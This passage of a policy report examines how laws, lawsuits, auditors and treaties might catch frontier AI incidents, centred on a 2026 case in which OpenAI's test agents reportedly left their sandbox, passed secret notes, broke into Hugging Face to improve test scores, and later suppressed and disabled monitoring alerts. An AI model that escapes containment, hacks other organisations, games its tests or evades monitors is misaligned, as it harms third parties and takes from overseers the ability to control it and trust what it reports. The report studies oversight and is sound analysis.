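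California and New York considered higher fines. California's bill originally set a maximum fine of $10 million, and New York's original RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York and Illinois also forbid developing or operating a frontier model in the state without registering, but the penalty for a large developer that doesn't register is $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes.

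A state lawsuit would harm a company in other ways, however, because it would be public and could produce evidence for customers, investors and people suing over the same incident. New York and Illinois don't allow private lawsuits for violations of these Acts, but they leave other legal duties in place. The laws therefore still depend partly on reputation, as voluntary pledges do, but they add a legal duty to report and an official with the power to sue, which make a breach more likely to become known.

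### Congress and the attempts to override state laws

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, although three bills were under consideration. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* attributes an earlier stalemate to disagreements over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government. In the summer of 2026, the law firm Hooper Lundy said federal lawmakers were still debating the scope and structure of national rules.

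Some people want Congress to pass a federal law that overrides state AI laws, but it has been reluctant so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

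An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one didn't stop states from passing AI laws. New York enacted the RAISE Act soon afterwards, and its governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July, with sponsors from both parties. The order may still have made other states more cautious, since a small state could lose a lot of broadband money over a law that affects only a few companies.

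The state laws include provisions for a future federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three laws let officials accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits. These clauses would prevent duplicate paperwork under a strong federal law, but they could not keep the state rules in force if Congress replaced them with weaker ones.

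### How far EU enforcement has gone

The EU has asked developers for information under the AI Act, but as of 6 December 2026 it had not fined any of them or opened a formal investigation into a frontier developer. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A proposal to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems doesn't directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

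The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and focused on systemic risk.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's break-ins. According to a summary of the story, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The investigators OpenAI invited in after the July incident had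 agreed not to examine its safeguards, whereas the AI Office can insist on answers and seek fines for misleading ones.

Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December. If it opens proceedings, it will probably have to defend its authority first, because lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

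## Can government oversight catch what companies miss?

Government oversight could catch some of what AI companies miss, but it caught nothing in July 2026. California's frontier AI law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. California's attorney general and a nonprofit have since sued the company, mostly under older and more general laws. Several proposals would put outsiders inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. Those outsiders would probably have noticed that OpenAI was running hacking tests without its best monitors, but they would also have needed the power to stop a test to make sure somebody acted on the warnings.

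### Why California's law did not apply

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

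The attack injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' deception counted under the law. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's hacking test as excluded. A lawyer could dispute that, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But the state would still have had to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, which is hard to do when the agents were mainly pursuing a better test score.

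The law also missed the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, and a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Reuters linked the hijacking to OpenAI in September.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is a sensible general rule, because an AI safety regulator does not need to know about a stolen laptop at OpenAI. But an AI system attacking another company without instructions is close to the centre of what the law is about. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

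### What the vetoed bill would have changed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to be able to shut the models down, and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to Newsom's veto message, which is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. The bill would have made large developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

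Eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's final text partly supports him. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. But an incident counted only if it also increased the risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage, so OpenAI could have disputed whether it had to report this one.

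An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could already shut down its tests, so a legal duty to keep a shutdown switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff on call saw no reason to use one. Annual audits might have mattered more. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to take extra measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee thought the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An auditor might still have missed the right test, but two years of practice would have made that less likely.

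### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to better protect their own systems against models that try to bypass security.

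OpenAI has a clear interest in this proposal. It was already planning to monitor its tests, which would take considerable computing power, and a law would make its rivals pay for the same precautions. It was also dealing with several investigations. That interest doesn't make the proposal a bad one, since a common rule is the usual remedy when careful companies lose out to careless ones.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is the weak part, because it covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May or the agents' takeover of an internal service in early July, because both happened on OpenAI's own systems. Those events gave OpenAI its chance to act in time. If developers had to report every agent that left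 its test environment without permission, the state would receive many trivial reports, but it would have heard about this case before the attack.

California lawmakers seem to want more than OpenAI proposed. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that they questioned AI executives at a hearing in late October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards.

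### The lawsuits

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack in late September, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued seven weeks later. The table's account of LASST's case comes from *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Its account of Bonta's case comes from *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

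| | LASST | California attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in San Francisco Superior Court | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Legal basis | California's computer crime law | California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance |
| Main claim | OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused its agents to | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and misled the public about safety |
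| Remedies sought | An order to stop OpenAI's agents hacking again | An order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of losses, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation |
| OpenAI's answer | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified |

LASST must answer the objection that the agents did the hacking without being told to by anyone at OpenAI. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which the computer crime law also requires. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The alert of 27 June will probably matter because it shows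 that OpenAI's staff knew agents had got out of bounds, though apparently not that the agents would attack anyone.

Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, so OpenAI may also dispute whether LASST is entitled to sue over an attack on someone else.

Bonta relies more on the argument that the incident "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). He also contrasts OpenAI's public promises about safety with its own findings. Boone reports that in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is worse news for industry monitoring than anything in the record from July, when OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to fool its staff.

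According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations would cost OpenAI $200,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 17,000 recorded actions in the attack on Hugging Face, the total would be about $42 million. If it counted each customer OpenAI misled, and there were a million, the total would be $2.5 billion. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the hacking claim, but a court order to change how it tests models would do more for safety than any of these penalties.

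OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. Much of the case against it comes from reports it chose to publish, and prosecutors have less to quote from a rival that has published nothing. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence didn't mean they had no similar incidents. If lawsuits mainly target the companies that disclose, companies will disclose less unless the law requires all of them to report.

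Both cases are at an early stage, and neither seems to have produced a ruling by early December. In his newsletter of 22 November, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta mentioned only that he had filed the suit.

### Before the event and afterwards

A law can set conditions before anything goes wrong, for example by requiring a monitor on every hacking test or letting an official stop a test. Liability applies afterwards, when a court makes a company pay or change its practices. Liability affects a company's earlier decisions only if the company expects to be caught and to face a significant financial loss.

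The main advantage of liability is that legislators don't have to foresee the accident. SB 53 doesn't mention an agent that breaks into another company to find test answers, but a court can still decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* explains that the main federal hacking law requires intent, which no human at OpenAI had. It suggests that negligence may fit better, because OpenAI deliberately turned off safeguards and ran models with hacking abilities in a poorly contained environment.

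The disadvantage is that this kind of oversight comes late. In early August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition had no quick way to order any of this. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), it also complained that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. An inspector could have checked that in an afternoon in June, but by August it was useful only as evidence for a lawsuit.

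Getting evidence after the event can also be slow. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Smalley reports his allegation that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, California, the most populous US state, still had no full list of incidents four months after the attack. A judge can force OpenAI to hand one over, but by then the company may have replaced the models involved.

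### The case against relying on regulators

Critics of regulation often begin by arguing that governments lack expertise. Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53, accept that frontier companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". California sends its incident reports to its emergency office, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Governments must also compete for the few people who understand frontier models. Since working on Singer's report, one contributor has joined the California office, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

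A regulator needs experts to judge whether a model is deceptive or how dangerous it could become. But the failures in May and June were much simpler. OpenAI had left a monitor off, and people who saw warnings didn't pass them to someone who could stop the tests. An experienced chemical plant inspector would understand both problems. Regulators lack access mainly because most legislatures haven't given it to them.

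The second complaint is that rules lag behind the technology. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that when SB 53 passed, no frontier company had reached its threshold for reporting an incident. Within a year, AI agents were attacking other companies. But lag doesn't explain why the law missed those attacks, since California's legislators had a broader definition of a reportable incident and narrowed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". If so, legislators could let the agency that receives the reports update the definition, which would take weeks instead of a legislative session.

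David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, questions the regulators' independence. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it for the industry's own benefit, in this case to shut out rivals. Sacks has a point, because a company with thousands of staff can cope with audits and risk assessments that would put a start-up out of business. OpenAI also began asking for tougher monitoring rules after it had decided to pay for the monitoring. Wiener, who was running for Congress, has received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

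However, lobbying weakened SB 53 for everyone, including the largest companies. Those companies evidently cared more about avoiding rules than using them against start-ups, which the revenue threshold mostly exempts anyway. Industry influence is a good reason to write rules in public and to keep regulators from moving straight into jobs at the companies they regulate. But it does little to justify preferring the September accord, which lets companies define the scope of their own oversight and so gives them more control than a captured regulator would.

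Reporting may also become a formality. A company can file an accurate summary of its procedures every quarter while nobody at the state has time to question it, and the public may then feel safer than it should. This happened to some extent with the chemical industry's certified management systems. The best protection is to ask for facts that a company would find hard to present favorably, such as how many times an agent left its test environment that quarter, who noticed, and how long the agent kept running. The figure of more than 80 incidents seems to have come from such questions. Even if OpenAI was as uncooperative as Bonta alleges, his office got a number that outsiders don't seem to have had before.

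### Auditors, resident evaluators and the power to say no

The September accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight, according to the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026). Most serious proposals keep the companies' own monitoring and add some public authority. The July incident is a useful test of these proposals, but a fairly easy one because everyone now knows what went wrong.

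An independent auditor could have compared OpenAI's list of agent runs with the list of runs covered by its chain-of-thought monitors and seen that the hacking tests were missing. The auditor could also have tried to reach the internet from inside the supposedly isolated environment. A similar check might have found the contractor's mistake that exposed Anthropic and Meta. But this works only if auditors can choose what to examine. Under Illinois's law, they will check whether a company follows its own framework, so they couldn't object to a lack of monitoring during tests if the framework didn't mention it. An auditor who visits once a year also couldn't have changed the decision on 27 June to let the test run.

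Evaluators placed inside a company would have had a better chance. They would work alongside its staff, with continuous access to its logs and the same alerts as its security team, but answer to someone else. In May, they might have seen the agents' message board. In July, they could have told the people repairing the broken service about it. None of the OpenAI employees who knew of the board did. The evaluators would also need AI tools to help them read transcripts, since the outside investigators in August couldn't get through 1,300 of them unaided.

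Evaluators who share an office with engineers for a year may start to adopt the engineers' views. American nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at every plant, but operators at Peach Bottom still slept on duty. If evaluators can only advise, a manager in a hurry can overrule them.

A government power to block risky training would give their advice some force. OpenAI's agents first acted without permission during training runs, and the training process had sometimes rewarded them for probing off-limits systems. A regulator who knew this could have ordered OpenAI to fix the rewards before continuing the training. Congressman Ro Khanna, who told Mission Local that he didn't regret opposing SB 1047, wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he calls "the exact issue that caused" the incident. Reinforcement learning was one cause, but the missing monitors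 and the mishandled alert also contributed.

This design has two gaps. OpenAI noticed the trend in training only when it reviewed old records after the attack, and a regulator can't act on something the company hasn't noticed. The attack on Hugging Face also came from agents that were taking a test, so authority over training alone might not have covered them. Officials would need authority over tests and internal use as well. A government could use that much power to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court would reduce the danger, but would also slow officials down.

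### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei combined most of these ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

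A mandatory risk assessment would have required OpenAI to write down, before the hacking test, what would happen if the agents got out and who would stop them. That might have exposed the confusion over who was in charge. But OpenAI might equally have written that the sandbox was secure, because it believed that. Outside testing wouldn't have helped much in July, and it carries its own risks. Models misbehaved during tests run by the UK government's AISI and by Anthropic's contractor.

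The waiting period is the most original part. It gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor and possibly passes on a hidden flaw. It wouldn't have prevented the July attack, since the agents were taking a test and not building a new model. But the dates give some idea of how long a wait would have to be. OpenAI's executives have traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A 60-day wait that began on 7 May would have ended on 6 July, when OpenAI was still treating its agents' takeover of an internal service as a technical fault. A 90-day wait would have left about two weeks to act on the discovery, assuming the attack that exposed the problem would still have happened when it did.

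Sacks's accusation fits the wait least well, because a wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, often Anthropic, and give its rivals time to catch up. The accusation better fits a power to block training, if the leading companies had a say in how officials used it.

The plan doesn't directly address the mistake of 5 July, when OpenAI repaired a service without understanding who had taken it over or why. An evaluator might have asked, but the plan wouldn't have required anyone to answer before the tests resumed. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts comes closer to addressing this mistake. A legislature could require every frontier developer to follow that rule and have an outside evaluator confirm the explanation before the run restarts.

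## What happens if only some countries impose controls?

Controls in only some countries would make a rogue AI less likely, as long as they cover most frontier developers and don't push much of the work elsewhere. There is little sign that safety laws have pushed work elsewhere yet, although the existing laws are mild. The bigger problem is that neither the United States nor China has a national law aimed at rogue AI. In 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they didn't agree to limit what anyone builds.

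### The case against acting alone

An AI system can do harm far from the people who built it. In May 2026, agents that Reuters later linked to San Francisco-based OpenAI hijacked a website in Germany. A country's strict rules can't protect it from a careless developer in another country. They may also drive development to places with weaker rules. If that happens, the strict country loses an industry and the world is no safer. Fauchet argues that if the United States adopts guardrails while China, Europe and others follow different rules or none, the effort becomes "symbolic at best".

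American officials who make this argument usually have China in mind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the best-known incidents of 2026 all involved American developers' models, though that may be partly because American companies disclose more. Even so, a German or Chinese official could easily see the United States as the country that lacks the necessary rules.

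Voluntary pledges have the same gap. All six companies that signed the September accord are American. Companies from several countries signed the Seoul commitments, but six had published nothing by the deadline. Five of those six were from outside the United States, including three from China. Some other non-US signatories did publish frameworks, including Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada.

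Chinese companies have also made their own pledges. Zhang and colleagues report that five more companies signed an updated version of the Chinese industry commitments in July 2025. The update calls for stronger assessment of how people might abuse frontier systems. So foreign developers do make commitments, but it is very hard for outsiders to find out whether they keep them.

### Five developers, three of them covered

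Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has five frontier developers and each has a 2% chance every year of causing a serious rogue AI incident. The chance that all five avoid one in a given year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one incident is about 9.6%. Now suppose that good rules cut a developer's chance from 2% to 0.5%.

| Who the rules cover | Yearly chance at each covered developer | Yearly chance at each of the others | Total |
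|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 2% | 9.6% |
| All five | 0.5% | – | 2.5% |
| Four | 0.5% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Three | 0.5% | 2% | 5.4% |
| Three, and leakage doubles the risk at the other two | 0.5% | 4% | 9.2% |
| Three, and the other two copy some of the rules | 0.5% | 1% | 3.5% |

Controls that cover three of five developers give about 60% of the benefit of covering all five. Leakage to the other two can cancel nearly all of that benefit, and if it raises the chance of a rogue AI system above about 4.2% at each of them, the controls do more harm than good.

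On these numbers, the case against partial regulation holds only if it would more than double the risk at every developer outside it. This could happen if much of the most dangerous work moved to those developers, or if they hurried to take advantage of their rivals' caution. The outcome in the last row is equally possible in principle, and in that case partial regulation works almost as well as universal regulation.

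The example treats all five developers as equally dangerous, but a developer whose models are a year behind is less likely to cause a serious rogue AI incident this year. Covering the leading developers therefore matters more than covering a majority.

### Where the developers and the chips are

The leading developers are all American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A single US federal law could cover all of them, and the EU's AI Act already covers those that sell in Europe. Their main foreign rivals are Chinese. Mistral, which is some way behind, is based in France, where the AI Act also applies.

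Computing power is concentrated too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, though Chinese companies may use more than that, since they can also rent chips abroad. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

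Concentration gives less protection than these figures suggest, because followers need fewer chips than leaders. Mistral trained Large 4 on only 4,000 chips. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a model becomes hard to control at some level of capability, rules that cover only the leaders may leave about a year before somebody outside the rules reaches the same level. That year could be valuable if companies like Hugging Face used it to prepare, but other measures would have to follow.

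Rules that slow the leaders might gain more time than that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader pauses, the follower starts to catch up, but it slows down as it has less left to learn from the leader.

Suppose the follower is eight months behind the leader and has been keeping pace. Suppose also that half its progress comes from the leader, and that this contribution shrinks in proportion as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 11 months to catch up, rather than the eight it would need at a constant pace. If three quarters of its progress comes from the leader, it needs nearly 15 months. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a cautious country probably wouldn't lose its lead almost at once, at least while its rivals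 rely heavily on copying.

### Have AI companies moved or withheld products?

No frontier developer is known to have moved its training abroad to escape a safety law. This is limited evidence that such laws don't drive developers away, because developers have had hardly any reason to leave. California's law has applied only since January 2026, costs a large developer very little, and rarely stops it from doing anything.

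Companies have more often threatened to leave a market or kept a product out of it. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act, but he retracted this within days. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months later than elsewhere. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple delayed its AI features there.

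These disputes were mainly about privacy and competition law, and several of the products eventually arrived. The disputes also didn't cause any development to move. A company that withholds a model from Europe still trains it in the same place, with the same risk of an escape, so delaying the European release does little to make the rest of the world safer.

Export controls provide the clearest example of companies moving AI work across a border to get round a rule. The United States restricts which chips China can buy, so Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions to cover chips in those overseas data centres, AsiaOne reports. Companies can evidently move their computing quite readily when a rule blocks something they badly need.

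A safety law that only requires reports and monitoring seems unlikely to double the risk elsewhere. But a law that stopped training runs for a long time might give a developer as much reason to go abroad as the Chinese companies had. Even then, an American developer would struggle to escape its own government by moving, since it would still need chips whose export the United States can block.

### What China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require

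| Country | Main duty on AI developers | Is loss of control covered? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Register generative AI services for the public and pass a security assessment before launch | Only in guidance that isn't binding | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and monitor for safety incidents | Not by name | Up to 30 million won, or about $20,000 |
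| Japan | Cooperate with government policy on AI | No | None |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | In voluntary testing | None |

China regulates AI more heavily than its reputation in American debates suggests. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a government-supervised assessment before release. American developers need no such approval at home. But the Chinese assessment mostly covers what a model writes, including whether it upholds "core socialist values", and doesn't apply to models a company uses only internally. It wouldn't cover an agent that broke out of a training run in Hangzhou, much as California's law didn't cover OpenAI's agents.

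Chinese officials treat loss of control as a serious risk in their published plans and guidance. Zhang and colleagues note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A government standards committee has made preventing loss of control one of its principles, and its emergency guidelines recommend automated, real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs. None of this guidance is binding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target content and ordinary security, and they want regulators to require every frontier developer to test for catastrophic risks and have a safety framework.

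South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem. It uses the same computing threshold as California and requires developers of models above it to manage risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The law also covers foreign developers, and large ones must appoint a local representative. However, the maximum fine is trivial for any company that can afford to build a model of that size, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

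Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology. The government can investigate problems and advise companies, but it can't fine them.

Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with developers' consent. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but in office it has kept to voluntary arrangements such as the Dumfries House Principles. The institute probably understands frontier models better than any other public body, but it cannot require developers to provide them. Britain could give it that power over at least one frontier developer without anyone else's agreement, because Google DeepMind does much of its work in London.

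### Selling in a market means following its rules

Countries with rules can influence developers in countries without them, most simply through market access. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it, and the fines depend on worldwide turnover. OpenAI and Anthropic replied to a letter from a European official about break-ins that began in security tests. They could have ignored it, but presumably they want to keep selling to Europeans.

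The threat of losing access to the European market works best on a company with many European customers and a product on sale. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use may have nothing to withdraw. A Chinese company that gives away its model weights and sells little in Europe has less to lose, and Europeans could probably still get a copy.

Rules can also spread beyond the places that adopt them. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer normally does it once for the whole world, so if one large market requires monitoring during training, users everywhere get the more closely monitored model. Governments also copy each other's rules, as New York and Illinois did with California's.

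Zhang and colleagues see a similar convergence among the EU, the American states and China, which now name much the same catastrophic risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. The framework includes thresholds for loss of control. But Chinese developers don't have to adopt it, and practice can differ widely even where documents are similar.

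### Chips as a lever

The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the high-speed memory. A handful of friendly governments can therefore decide who gets the best chips, and the United States has used this to limit China's access. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model.

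In the five-developer example, export controls might remove one of the two developers outside the rules, lowering the total from 5.4% to 3.5%. They wouldn't make the other more careful and could make it less careful. OpenAI's new safety monitoring takes about a fifth more computing, and a company that is short of chips may be the least willing to use them for monitoring.

Controls also become less effective as the other country learns to do without the restricted goods. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own supply, although he thought China was "probably many years behind". MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) says chips were absent from the May summit partly because getting the curbs lifted had become less urgent for China.

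The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues against any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would offer China better chips in return for stronger safety measures. There is a good practical reason to agree, since China could quietly stop monitoring its models after the chips were delivered, and the United States couldn't easily take them back. The difficulty is that chips are the main thing China has wanted from AI talks with the United States. The first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted.

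### What a treaty would involve

An agreement between the main AI powers would close the gap directly. There are several detailed proposals, many of which borrow from nuclear arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a plan for an International AI Agency modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty that would put AI chips under international monitoring.

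Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and four would require approval before certain training runs. The proposals concentrate on chips because, unlike software, chips are physical objects that people can count.

Inspectors would have three jobs:

- They would have to make sure nobody used the monitored chips for forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible, because inspectors could always cut the power to a building if they couldn't tell what was running there.
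- They would have to follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. This also looks feasible, since there are so few factories.
- They would have to find chips that somebody had hidden before the treaty began. This is the hardest job, and two of the eight proposals include no measures for it.

Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones start to look like any other building, so a cluster the size of Mistral's, with 4,000 chips, might well escape notice. If a government hid 1% of the world's current stock, it would have about 200,000 chips, enough for 50 such clusters. Whistleblowers, sales records and electricity bills would reveal some of them, but smaller sites have fewer employees who might talk.

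*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more doubtful about the technology as a whole. It finds that the international proposals rely on tools that don't yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a company trained. This is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment, because their fallback needs only inspectors, cameras and a power switch, though they don't address whether any government would accept it. Until remote monitoring is ready, the draft treaty would probably also need either continuous on-site inspection or idle chips. China and the United States would each have to let the other's inspectors, or somebody both trusted, into their most valuable data centres.

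Even perfect chip counting would reveal only that a company was training a large model, not whether AI agents inside the company had started a message board. To check that, an inspector would need to read logs and transcripts, as METR's staff did, and a government is unlikely to show those to a rival. A treaty could more realistically require each country to place its own auditors inside its AI companies, and use chip inspections to confirm that no large developer was left out of the audits.

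### Why an agreement might not last

Gan's model includes the decision to join an agreement, the cost of monitoring and the possibility that one side secretly continues development. In the model, cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The "clock" in the title comes from the growth of computing power. As chips improve during a pause, a country that cheats can more quickly reach the level at which development was paused, leaving the other side less time to notice and respond.

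In Gan's calibration, an agreement can last until month 25.5 if the two sides also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, and until month 31.8 if monitoring becomes half as expensive. The inputs are too uncertain to justify the decimals, but the results are still a reason to fund verification before there is a treaty, and to treat a pause as perhaps two or three years in which to get something done.

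The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example than the model. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join, so producers had less to gain by moving there. An AI treaty could similarly deny chips to countries that refused to join, which would be easier while so few companies make the chips.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

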